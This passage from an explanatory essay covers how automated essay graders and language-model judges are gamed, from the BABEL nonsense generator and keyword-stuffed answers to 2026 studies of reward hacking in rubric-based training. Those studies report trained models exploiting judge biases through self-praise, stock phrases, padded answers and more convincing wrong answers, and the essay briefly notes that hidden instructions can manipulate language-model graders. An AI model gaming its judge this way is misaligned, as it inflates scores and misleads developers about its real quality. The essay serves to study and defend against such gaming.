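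Attali and Burstein also studied almost 2,000 school students who each wrote two essays. E-rater's scores for the two essays had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.58 for the average of two human raters, so the program was about as consistent as a pair of people. But a grader that only counted words might also be very consistent, since some students always write more than others. Attali and Burstein acknowledge that counting words alone can produce agreement almost as good as that between two humans, and that such a grader would clearly not be valid. They also cite a study of writing outside the test, in which e-rater's scores correlated somewhat less strongly with other signs of writing ability than human scores did.

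Length may predict scores among sincere writers, but that does not make an extra sentence valuable in itself. Perelman compares features such as length to full bookshelves, which suggest that their owner is well read, although an interior decorator can buy books by the foot.

An invented grader on a six-point scale shows how the problem escapes notice. It awards

1 + 0.005 × (number of words) + 10 × (share of rare words).

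| Essay | Words | Rare words | Machine | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but sincere | 200 | 2% | 2.2 | 2 |
| Sound | 300 | 5% | 3.0 | 3 |
| Strong | 500 | 6% | 4.1 | 4 |
| Very strong | 640 | 8% | 5.0 | 5 |
| Nonsense | 500 | 15% | 5.0 | 1 |

On the four sincere essays, the machine's score is always within 0.2 points of the reader's. All four essays made sense, so the machine could not have learned from them that an essay has to make sense. If one essay in a thousand were nonsense of this kind, the machine's average error would rise by only about 0.004 points, so a study of overall agreement would probably miss it.

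The sound essay can also score higher without added nonsense. Adding 100 words of plain padding raises its score to about 3.4, and swapping 15 ordinary words for rare ones brings it to 3.75, which rounds to 4. A brilliant essay of 300 words with 5% rare words still gets 3.0. Perelman recounts that several early real grading programs made the same mistake, giving the Gettysburg Address 2s and 3s. The speech was not written as an exam answer, but at 271 words it would have been at a disadvantage even as one.

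### The experts who tried to fool e-rater

For *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), ETS invited writing specialists, linguists, language-testing experts and software experts to try to fool its automated essay grader, e-rater. They had detailed information about how e-rater worked, and they wrote essays that they hoped it would score higher or lower than the essays deserved. Trained readers then marked the same essays.

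According to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the US National Council of Teachers of English, human readers were within one point of each other 92% of the time, but e-rater was within one point of the readers only 65% of the time. E-rater scored essays too high more often than too low. Some essays that it gave a 6 repeated whole paragraphs. Others used key phrases from the question but simply agreed with an argument they were supposed to analyse. It gave scores that were too low to essays with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions.

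Experts wrote these essays to expose e-rater's weaknesses, so the 65% doesn't measure its accuracy on ordinary essays. It shows that informed people could find the weaknesses, and that some of the methods, such as copying a paragraph, needed no expertise. In a 2014 summary of the study, Powers and colleagues report that later versions of e-rater flag this kind of repetition and send the essay straight to human raters.

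### Nonsense that scored six

Supporters of automated grading responded to such results by arguing that experts could fool the machines but students could not. Perelman explains in *BABEL Generator*, a web page about his experiment, that he decided to test this claim with a program less intelligent than any student. In 2014 he and three undergraduates built BABEL, the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, over four weekly meetings. It takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical paragraphs full of long, rare words. One sample includes the question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?"

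All four grading programs the team could obtain gave BABEL essays high scores. Perelman says ETS would no longer give him direct access to e-rater unless he let ETS review anything he planned to publish, so he paid to use Score It Now, a GRE practice site that graded essays with e-rater. To make longer essays, he generated two texts from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together. His page lists 38 scores, which rise steadily with length.

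| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–536 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 558–946 | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| 955–998 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

All the essays were meaningless, but even the shortest scored in the upper half of the scale. Real candidates would have been less likely to get the perfect scores, because the GRE allowed 30 minutes for each essay and writing 950 words in that time would have required typing more than 30 words a minute without stopping to think. On this evidence, a candidate who wrote 500 words of nonsense could expect a 4 from e-rater.

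Even that candidate would probably not have received a 4 in the real exam, where at least one person also read every essay. Under the GRE's rules as of March 2020, which Perelman quotes, ETS averaged the human and machine scores only if they closely agreed, and otherwise used two human scores. BABEL showed what kind of writing e-rater scored highly, but those scores would have directly become final marks only in a test with no human readers.

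### The detector that ETS built

Cahill and colleagues confirmed the finding on a much larger scale, using BABEL to generate over 100,000 essays for five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. The 2016 version, which had new features for coherence and grammar, lowered many scores to 3 on three of the tasks. Scores didn't change on a task that asks candidates to compare two sources.

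The researchers then trained a separate program to recognise BABEL essays from the features that e-rater already measured. They used a random forest, which combines the classifications of many decision trees. After training on about 165,000 essays, it classified 41,260 new ones without a mistake. Nearly half of the new essays were sincere essays by students, which the researchers had chosen to match the BABEL essays' e-rater scores.

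They also ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real exams. The paper's results for all five tasks add up to 90 wrong flags, or about one essay in 4,800. The figure of 76 in its abstract is for one task. Human raters had judged 58 of the 90 essays unscorable, given 31 the lowest score of 1 and given one a 2. Flagged essays went to another human reader, so a wrong flag did the candidate little harm. The earlier test may have produced no wrong flags because it included few essays this weak. Its sincere essays had to match the scores of BABEL's essays, which e-rater had scored generously.

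BABEL essays were easy to catch because their vocabulary was so extreme. In all five tasks, their values on the vocabulary sophistication feature barely overlapped with those of sincere essays, so a cut-off on that feature alone would have caught nearly all of them. E-rater's scoring formula gave credit for sophisticated words but included no check for vocabulary unlike any student's.

A detector trained on one generator's output may fail on other nonsense, so Cahill and colleagues tried a more general measure of cohesion. It uses statistics from a large body of news text to estimate how closely related each pair of words in an essay is, then averages the results. In four of the tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays only reached the level of the least cohesive sincere ones. On the task with two sources, the groups overlapped considerably. The average also doesn't depend on word order, so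 scrambling a good essay would leave its cohesion unchanged.

### Whether the detector solved a real problem

Perelman called the detector "a solution in search of a problem", because no student could run BABEL during an exam. He suspected its purpose was public relations. He thought BABEL's essays had shown that e-rater could not judge meaning, and the new version still gave them middling to high scores before flagging them. The detector would not catch a student who had memorised rare words and learned to pad an essay.

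Cahill and colleagues concede much of this. They call BABEL an extreme form of gaming that no student is likely to reproduce, and warn that an essay mixing some nonsense with reasonable text may be harder to spot. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a grader's failure on absurd essays reveals about its scores for real ones.

The strongest evidence that milder tricks do little is a 2014 study in which Bejar, Flor and colleagues replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. E-rater's score stayed the same for 80% to 90% of the essays. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay, far fewer than in BABEL's prose. He is right that the study doesn't cover heavier use, but ten memorised words that fit the topic are a lot for a candidate to work in, and using more would be more obvious to a human reader.

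Results from real candidates are more worrying. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) found that e-rater gave GRE essays on a general issue by candidates from mainland China an average of 3.74, while human raters gave them 3.29. Ramineni and colleagues found the same 0.45-point gap in another sample. Perelman suggests that e-rater may favour Mandarin speakers because it fails to detect many wrongly used articles, such as "a" and "the". However, e-rater and human raters gave almost identical average scores to issue essays by candidates in Taiwan, where Mandarin is also the main language.

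Bridgeman and colleagues therefore suspected that the gap came from mainland coaching schools that encourage students to memorise long passages of general text. They noted that the gap was smaller for essays analysing a given argument, where stock text is harder to use. But a later ETS study found that such text was common in essays from China, particularly in the argument task, according to a quotation in *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, a post on the test-preparation blog TOEFL Resources. The 2013 study of stock phrases in GRE essays also found no evidence that they affected scores. Memorised text is still the most plausible cause, but Ramineni and colleagues also found that the mainland candidates wrote longer essays than average, with more sophisticated words and more language errors. Expert raters who reviewed the largest disagreements thought e-rater overvalued length and was too lenient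 about language errors. Such scoring could produce a gap even among students who had memorised nothing.

The mismatch can also lower other sincere writers' scores. Bridgeman and colleagues reported that African American candidates averaged 3.1 from e-rater and 3.3 from human raters on the argument essays. At the time, the GRE used e-rater only to check human scores, which limited the effect of either gap on the final mark. Once ETS began averaging the human and e-rater scores, a gap of 0.45 could add more than 0.2 points to an essay's mark if the two scores were close enough to count as agreeing.

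Defenders of automated grading reply that the programs are designed for people who write in good faith. This is reasonable for practice essays, because a student who fools a tutor learns nothing. But in an exam that decides a university place or a visa, some candidates will look for any advantage. Attali and Burstein treat this as a serious objection and acknowledge that, when they wrote, only one published study had tested it directly. Peter Greene, a former English teacher who sides with Perelman in his blog post *No, Software Still Can't Grade Student Essays*, asks what it could mean to communicate in good faith with software that doesn't understand.

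Good faith is also harder to define than either side suggests. A student whose teacher recommends longer essays and more impressive words may sincerely follow that advice to write well, and her essay will get worse in ways that raise its score. A detector for fraudulent essays should not flag her, so the scoring features have to change. Cahill and colleagues also recommend this when they call for better measures of meaning.

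### Keywords in short answers

Short-answer questions usually test whether a student knows something, so a grader has to check content more than style. The simplest method is to look for expected words. A good answer about why a city became rich will probably mention trade, so a program can search for "trade". But it will fail a student who writes "merchants sold goods there" and pass one who writes "trade had nothing to do with it".

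In September 2020, when the pandemic had moved many American schools online, The Verge reported on a boy whose history answers scored 50 out of 100 on the learning platform Edgenuity. The marks appeared so quickly that his mother, the historian Dana Simmons, realised no teacher could have read his work. She and her son worked out that the program graded answers by keywords, so he began to write two full sentences followed by a string of possibly relevant words, and received full marks.

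According to Edgenuity's help pages, answers to some questions earned 100% if they contained at least one keyword and 0% if they contained none. On other questions, the percentage depended on how many keywords the answer contained. Under either rule, adding a word could raise the score but never lower it, so a student who was unsure had good reason to list every word that might be a keyword. Students may not have needed to write any sentences before the list.

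A penalty for irrelevant words would make long lists riskier, but a student could still list only the likely ones. The cohesion measure from the BABEL study would not help much, because a list of words about trade is highly cohesive. To tell a list from an answer, a grader has to check how the words relate to one another, for example whether the student says that trade caused the city's wealth or resulted from it.

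More sophisticated programs can also be gamed. Cahill and colleagues describe a study in which Higgins and Heilman tested three of the best open-source systems from a public short-answer grading competition. They made answers longer, added words from the question and inserted general academic vocabulary. Some of these tricks had a large effect, but the systems differed greatly, and nobody could have predicted the differences from their designs alone. A school that buys a grader therefore needs test results for that product.

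### Automated exam scoring in 2025 and 2026

Large exams now differ widely in how much they rely on machine scoring. The Duolingo English Test scores writing and speaking automatically, while IELTS still uses human examiners for both. Pearson's PTE Academic relied mainly on automated scoring for years, but in August 2025 it added human review of the content of several kinds of answer. The GRE uses both a human rater and e-rater to score its one remaining essay. The GMAT, an early user of e-rater, has dropped its essay.

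American states have also adopted automated scoring for school exams. Texas has used it for most written answers in its state tests since the 2023–24 school year, with human scorers reading roughly a quarter of them. In Massachusetts in 2025, an automated system gave wrong scores to about 1,400 student essays, even though nobody had tried to game it. A teacher uncovered the problem when she noticed that her pupils' scores did not fit what they had written.

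Language models have changed the technology more than they have changed these arrangements. A feature-based grader needs human-scored essays before it can assign weights, but a language model can mark an answer from a rubric alone. It can also respond to meaning, so it should judge BABEL's prose much better than e-rater did. Walsh and Ivan's grader also lowered the scores of answers pasted in twice.

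A grader that responds to an essay's meaning can still apply the wrong standard. In 2024, Johnson and Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o score over 13,000 school essays without any training on human scores. On a six-point scale, its scores averaged almost a point lower than those of human raters, and the difference was larger for Asian American students. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the gap may differ in newer ones. An examiner would still have to compare a new model's scores with human raters' scores, both overall and for different groups of students. Language-model graders can also be manipulated by instructions hidden in an answer, which could not have worked on a word counter.

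Memorised answers are difficult for any of these programs because the text is often good English, but the candidate did not compose it. Pearson's detector, which Samant and colleagues describe, searches each essay for passages that closely match known templates or the wording of the question, then calculates how much text is left. It uses the amounts of matching and remaining text to decide whether the answer is heavily templated.

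Experts had labelled 55 of the 106 essays in the test set as heavily templated. The detector caught 32 of them, or 58%, and wrongly flagged none of the other 51. Some of the essays it missed used templates that were not yet on the list. Pearson set the detector to be cautious because an honest candidate who was falsely accused could lose a university place or a visa. A sample of 51 is too small to establish that wrong flags are rare. Even if the true rate were about 6%, a sample that size would produce none roughly one time in twenty.

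Human raters also struggled with these answers. Two raters judged whether each of 4,000 responses contained any templated language, and they disagreed on 910. Samant and colleagues explain that raters usually give the candidate the benefit of the doubt when they first see a template, and recognise it only after seeing nearly the same words several times. A program that can search every answer at once has an advantage, provided someone keeps its list up to date.

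The detector seems to have changed the advice candidates receive. Online videos increasingly warn that a template alone won't earn a high score, and that candidates must write on the topic, fill the template's gaps with more than single words and avoid language errors in what they add. Pearson's researchers find this encouraging because following the advice means answering the question in correct English. But a candidate can follow all of it and still begin with a memorised template, and the study does not measure how many points the template still earns.

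## Using a language model as the judge

Language models can mark school essays, and AI developers also use them to mark the output of other language models. No test suite can check whether medical advice is clear or a report is complete. Experts would need years to mark the million or so answers that a single training run can produce, while a language model can mark them in a day or two.

### Scores, comparisons, rubrics and references

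A judge can score one answer at a time, or compare two answers and pick the better one. The order in which a judge sees two answers can bias its choice, whereas a score for one answer does not depend on the others, as *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) points out. A comparison also doesn't measure how good either answer is on its own, so an exam with a pass mark needs scores, while a contest with one winner can use comparisons. Scoring 16 answers takes 16 judgments, but comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

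The developer also has to decide whether to give the judge a rubric. A judge with a rubric decides whether an answer meets each criterion, such as listing at least three symptoms, and a program adds up the points. An expert can then check each decision, whereas it is hard to tell what earned the mark when the judge gives only an overall impression. But an answer gets no points for good qualities that the rubric leaves out.

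Giving the judge a reference answer turns much of the judging into matching, which suits questions with one right answer. Judges without a reference tend to give credit to wrong answers, according to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), while judges that rely only on references give low scores to correct answers that the references omit. Some tasks have no suitable reference, which is why *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) left one dataset out of its reference-based tests.

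The material a judge is given can matter more than the choice of model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found this on seven public benchmarks, using three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold. A reference answer helped on questions with a single answer. But for news summaries, adding a correct reference summary undid most of the benefit of giving the judge the original article. An article has many good summaries, so the judge may have marked down those that differed from the reference. On two kinds of task, a system's answers got worse when it revised them using feedback from a judge that lacked the necessary material.

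### How a verdict becomes a reward

Suppose a developer wants a model to give better medical answers. For each question, the model writes perhaps 16 answers and the judge scores them all. The training algorithm then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Both main studies below use a version of this method called Group Relative Policy Optimization.

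Training a model repeatedly against the same judge amplifies the judge's small preferences. Suppose 2% of early answers end with a polite offer of more help, and the judge slightly overvalues that ending. Those answers will beat their group's average a little more often than they deserve, so the next version of the model will write more of them. This repeats until nearly every answer ends that way. By then the ending no longer raises an answer above its group, but training doesn't push the model to drop it either. If an exam board used the same judge to mark each essay once, the preference would still affect the marks, but it wouldn't be amplified.

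### True quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, break a judge's score into three parts:

*J* = *r* + *B* + *ε*

Here *r* is the answer's true quality. The bias, *B*, is everything the judge systematically overvalues or undervalues, such as length, flattery or self-praise. The noise, *ε*, is random error, as likely to raise a score as to lower it. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the average bias in the model's favour while average true quality stays the same or falls.

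An invented example shows why a model trained on a judge's scores learns the judge's bias and not its noise. Suppose a judge adds 0.05 to any answer that compliments the user, and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. If two answers are equally good and only one contains a compliment, that one wins about 55% of the time. A developer who read a few dozen verdicts would probably not notice the bias. Over *n* answers of each kind, however, the noise in the difference between the two average scores has a standard deviation of only 0.3 × √(2/*n*). With 10,000 of each, that is about 0.004, or one-twelfth of the bias.

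If the compliment also lowers the answer's quality by *c*, the average difference is 0.05 − *c*. Training will therefore make compliments more common as long as *c* is less than 0.05, even though each one makes the answer slightly worse. A judge that overrates every answer equally has no such effect, so training reinforces only features that vary between answers and that the model can produce.

Noise still slows learning, and a bias is easy to mistake for noise. A judge's error on one answer averages out only if its errors on similar answers are in the opposite direction. Averaging several judges' scores does not remove an error they all share, as with the camera readings of a gymnast's hip.

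### Planting one bias at a time

In ordinary training, nobody can observe true quality, and a judge has many biases at once. Wang and colleagues therefore planted biases of their own. They trained Alibaba's small language model Qwen3-4B to follow detailed instructions and answer health questions. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored each answer against a rubric. A second judge, built on the same larger model, looked only for one feature that the planted bias favored and added 0.5 to the score if it found that feature. The researchers could then track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

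They dated the start of hacking to the step when the bonus had clearly opened a gap between the two scores and the feature had become common among the top-scoring answers. Any cut-off is arbitrary, so they tried twelve combinations of cut-offs and used the most frequent result.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Hacking began at step | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | 33.3 |
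| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | A fixed layout | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Praise of its own answer | 478 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | A warm tone | Never | – |
| Health | None | – | 47.4 |
| Health | A warm tone | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain phrases | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Praise of its own answer | 460 | 36.1 |
| Health | A fixed layout | Never | – |

In six of the eight runs with a planted bias, the score with the bonus kept rising after hacking began, while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The model learned to repeat the word "empower", organise answers in three parts, end health advice with "feel free", and add notes saying that its answer met every requirement. Before training, it had scored 31.7 on the instruction test and 42.8 on the health test. All three hacked models on the instruction task, and the one that praised its own answers on the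 health task, finished below those scores.

A feature took hold sooner if good answers already tended to contain it. In the first 60 steps on the instruction task, the odds that a good answer contained the favoured words were 1.09 times the odds for a poor one. The ratio was 0.86 for the layout and 0.53 for self-praise, and hacking began in that order. The health task showed the same pattern. When a feature accompanies good answers, training rewards it along with them. Three cases per task are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, shortcuts will be hard to spot early in training because the first to spread will be those that look like part of a good answer.

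Reducing the bonus delayed the hacking but did not prevent it. For the phrases in health answers, hacking began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 133 with 0.3. In the earlier example of a writer with ten units of effort, a lower weight on surface polish greatly reduced gaming, because polish took effort away from substance. But adding "feel free" to an answer takes a language model almost no effort, so even a small bonus can make it worthwhile.

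A feature's difficulty slowed the hacking more. When the researchers directly asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the layout only 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The layout also spread much more slowly once the model found it, whatever the size of the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two runs without hacking, the feature was too rare in that kind of answer for the model to find it in time.

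A second language model used as a judge can fail to detect the damage. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model from the instruction task scored 10.5, while the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge gave higher scores to some of the same habits.

An AI agent that could compare answers from different stages of training, without seeing the separate scores, detected hacking in all six runs. Monitors that examined each sampled stage separately missed it in three. The agent also usually dated the start of the hacking to within a few steps of the reference period.

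These runs show clearly how a known bias spreads, but they are weaker evidence of how strong natural biases are. A bonus of 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1 is large, and real judges have several weaker preferences that may overlap. The rubric score is also only a proxy for true quality. Two of the researchers marked a sample of answers and differed from the judge by an average of 0.095, which suggests that the judge applied the rubric reasonably well. But they used the same rubric, so their check could not reveal anything the rubric left out.

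### Faults of the judge

A rubric-based score can be biased in two ways. The judge can give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or it can correctly apply a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), without planting any biases.

The researchers, from Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model from Alibaba, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. They ran the training once with a weak, cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three much more capable models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. These models were not used in the training.

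To find out what the model was learning in training, the researchers looked at criteria the training judge had newly credited since the last check, 25 steps earlier. They counted a credit as false only if all three panel members rejected it.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
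| Share of new credit that was false, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Share of new credit that was false, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score, best | 0.293 | 0.319 |
| HealthBench score, step 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, some of the apparent progress was false from the first check. But the panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then levelled off and slipped to 0.36 by step 450. In science it peaked at the same step and then fell slightly. The weak judge's own score kept rising almost to the end, so a developer who watched only that score would have had no reason to stop. The model's score peaked earlier, at step 200, on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics by physicians. It had risen from 0.214, and by step 450 it had lost about a fifth of that gain.

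With the strong judge, the training score and the panel's score rose together. Some of the new credit was still false, but the false share did not grow. Versions of the trained model with 14 and 32 billion parameters, instead of 7 billion, exploited the weak judge at about the same rate, so the problem wasn't limited to the small model.

The researchers then used a language model to sort 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some, such as recommending rest when the criterion required rest and a blood test. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or didn't support. In the other 29%, the answer mentioned a related idea or the right general topic but not the specific point. The trained model had learned to write longer answers that touched on the rubric's criteria without fully meeting them, and under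 the weak judge its medical answers became about four times as long.

The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many. The difference between the judges had looked much smaller before training. When medical and science experts marked a different set of answers, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with them scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, on a measure that weights passes and fails equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both, about the same as the panel members. A difference of a few points in accuracy on ordinary answers can become large once a model trains against the judge, because training steers the model toward cases in which the judge is wrong.

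The panel could also be wrong, since its members could share blind spots with the judges they checked. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training set-up only once. The fall in the HealthBench score supports their conclusion, but another language model assigned that score.

### Omissions in the rubric

The strong judge did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared medical answers from the original model with answers from the model trained under that judge. The three panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

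The ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7, suggest why:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the points in these rubrics were for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear style, and less than 9% were for avoiding something, such as a false statement. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but can't foresee every way an answer might be wrong, bloated or off topic.

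Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for listing three side effects, 1 for advising a visit to the doctor and 1 for making no false statements. A judge that applies this rubric perfectly gives 7 out of 10 to a short, accurate answer that leaves out the side effects, and 9 to one that lists them but also says, falsely, that the drug is safe in pregnancy.

Training had the effect that would be expected from these weights. The model went from earning 27.6% of the points for including things to earning 42.5%, while its share of the points for avoiding things slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers nearly tripled in length. Answers that met more of the criteria for including things also made more claims, and more false ones, although the proportion of false claims was no higher. The model had come to state more facts, with no less care about each one, and the rubric hardly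 penalised the errors among them.

The comparison without the rubric was not entirely neutral, because the judges were still told to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list containing several mistakes. They also rated correctness by the number of false claims, which counts against long answers. A patient might reasonably want the same thing, but different instructions could have produced a smaller gap. The researchers acknowledge that they have shown a correlation between the rubrics' emphasis and the decline, and have not tested whether rebalancing the points would prevent it.

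This result limits what we can learn from the planted biases. Wang and colleagues used a rubric score as their measure of true quality, so they would have counted a long, error-filled answer as real progress if it satisfied the rubric.

### Verdicts predictable from the rubric

A rubric can also influence the judge in ways its writer didn't intend. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a program to predict a judge's verdicts on medical answers from the text of each criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on passes and on fails, was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge was more likely to give a fail when a criterion was longer or contained words such as "not" and "fails".

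This alone doesn't show that the judge ignored the answers. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so even a perfect judge would fail most answers on the hard ones, and a program could learn which ones those are. The researchers therefore tested the judge more directly by keeping the criterion the same and giving the judge two answers, one written to meet the criterion and one written to violate it.

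The judge assessed both answers correctly in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each verdict. It passed about 59% of the answers meant to meet the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it. A small language model wrote the pairs, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers inspected them.

Reversing the criterion but not the answer changed the verdict as intended even less often, in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. In most of the other cases, the answer failed both versions of the criterion. This test is harder to interpret because an answer can deserve to fail both. For example, if one version requires the answer to say that a drug is safe and the other that it is unsafe, an answer that doesn't mention safety meets neither.

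The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model even compared with the weak judge above. Bagaria and colleagues argue that model capacity is not the problem, but they did not test a larger judge. Their results are a good reason to check a judge this small before using it, but weaker evidence about the best judges.

### Judging without a reference answer

A judge with neither a rubric nor a reference has to rely on its own knowledge. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models such a judge as working out its own answer and accepting any answer that agrees with it. If the judge can solve a share *c* of questions with *k* options, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, it accepts a correct answer with probability *c* and a particular wrong one with probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1). A judge that can solve 70% of four-option questions would accept 70% of correct answers and 10%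 of wrong ones.

Real judges can do much worse, because they may not work out an answer themselves. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used Qwen3-4B both to answer school mathematics problems and to judge its own answers without an answer key. Zhou then trained the model to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and measured accuracy against a hidden answer key that was not used in training. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy had stayed at about 20%.

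The model had learned to make wrong answers more convincing. The wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter on average after training than before, so a preference for length does not explain the result. They also fooled models not used in the training. Qwen3-14B, a larger related model, accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% after. A panel of three models from different companies, all of which had to agree, accepted 44% before and 65% after, averaged over three runs. Training directly against this panel's verdict raised its false passes from 41% to 73%. A panel gives little protection if the same features make a wrong answer look plausible to every member.

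Zhou had deliberately stopped the model from reasoning step by step, which kept its accuracy low. Low accuracy leaves room for a large gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy, because that gap cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason, it started with 84% of answers correct, and the gap after training was only about 9 percentage points. The danger is therefore greatest on questions the model usually gets wrong, which are also the ones a developer most wants it to improve on. A repeat with Google's Gemma model led to hacking in three runs out of five.

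The judge could have caught most of these errors, since it could solve 93% of the problems itself. Telling it to recompute the answer before judging helped little, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. But when it had to write down its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2%, even with the candidate answer in view. Zhou concludes that seeing a candidate answer had anchored the judge to it. Extra reasoning may also explain part of the improvement, at least in the repeat with Gemma, where the judge that solved the problem first was allowed a much longer response than the one that only gave a score. The method also needs a judge that can solve the problem, and on programming tasks it made the smallest judge slightly worse.

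Judges without references can also be too strict. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested them on 4,530 answers to numerical questions about perovskite solar cell research. Without a reference, Claude Opus wrongly rejected 30.7% of the correct answers because it could not verify the statistics itself. This fits the view that a judge can only confirm answers it could have worked out itself.

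### Matching answers to a reference

Some experiments have found automated judges much harder to fool. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026), Khatore and colleagues gave a language model a reference answer and asked it whether free-text answers matched. They told the models taking the test to write at length, to give several answers when unsure, or to put the correct answer near the start and contradict it later. These tricks did not raise the scores and often lowered them. Judges that could only mark an answer correct or incorrect were harder to fool than those that could give partial credit.

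This is compatible with the findings about reward hacking, because tasks differ in how much gaming can raise a wrong answer's score. Padding may make an answer look more complete to a judge with a rubric, or more plausible to a judge with nothing to check it against, but it doesn't make a wrong number match the answer key. Partial credit allows some gaming, because an answer that hedges between several possibilities partly matches the reference.

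The answer-matching study also put less pressure on its judge. Its models followed instructions to try a few obvious tricks, while the models in the other studies had thousands of attempts, with a score after each one, to find what their judges overvalued. In Zhou's experiments, the same training method produced no inflation and raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points when the reward was an exact match with the correct answer instead of the judge's opinion. A reference answer can therefore withstand training and not only simple tricks, at least when a program compares the final numbers.

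A language model matching answers is less exact. In the solar-cell study, Qwen3-14B had the reference answers and still accepted 10.3% of wrong answers and rejected 16.6% of correct ones. Because most answers were wrong, false passes outnumbered false fails, and the measured accuracy was 25.2% when the true figure was 20.4%. If the falsely passed answers share a feature that a model can learn to produce, training could make them more common, though the answer-matching study did not test this.

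Much of the work that developers now give to language-model judges also has no reference answer. Unlike a sum, a medical question can have many good answers, which is why the ones in Mahmoud and colleagues' study came with rubrics.

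## Checking a scoring rule before relying on it

Before anyone trained a model against them, the weak and strong judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study agreed with medical and science experts almost equally well. A developer who had compared them only in this way could reasonably have chosen the cheaper one. A better check includes the kind of work the judge will see once people or AI systems are aiming at its scores. It has five steps:

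1. Collect careful reference verdicts on a sample of real work.
2. Measure false passes and false fails separately.
3. Probe cases near each threshold.
4. Let informed people try to win points they don't deserve.
5. Repeat the check after competitors have adapted.

### Why average agreement is not enough

Suppose an exam board has a grader that gives the right verdict on 95% of sincere answers but only 20% of gamed ones. If a share *g* of the candidates game the test, its overall accuracy is

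*A* = 0.95(1 − *g*) + 0.20*g*.

With 1% of candidates gaming, accuracy is 94.25%. In a trial of 1,000 answers, chance would typically move the result by about 0.7 points, so the board could not distinguish 94.25% from 95%. With 40% gaming, accuracy falls to 65%, although the grader has not changed.

A trial before launch usually resembles the 1% case, because candidates have no reason yet to study the grader. The board should therefore test gamed answers as a separate group, even if it has to write them itself, and report the grader's accuracy on both groups. It can't know how many candidates will game the grader, but it can use the two figures to calculate overall accuracy for any share. Here, accuracy drops below 90% once about 7% of candidates are gaming.

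### Reference verdicts and the two kinds of error

Experts who supply reference verdicts should judge the work by the intended criterion rather than the encoded rule. If they apply the program's angle limit to a vault, they can only find out whether the program measures the angle correctly. They also have to judge whether the vault deserves credit as a layout.

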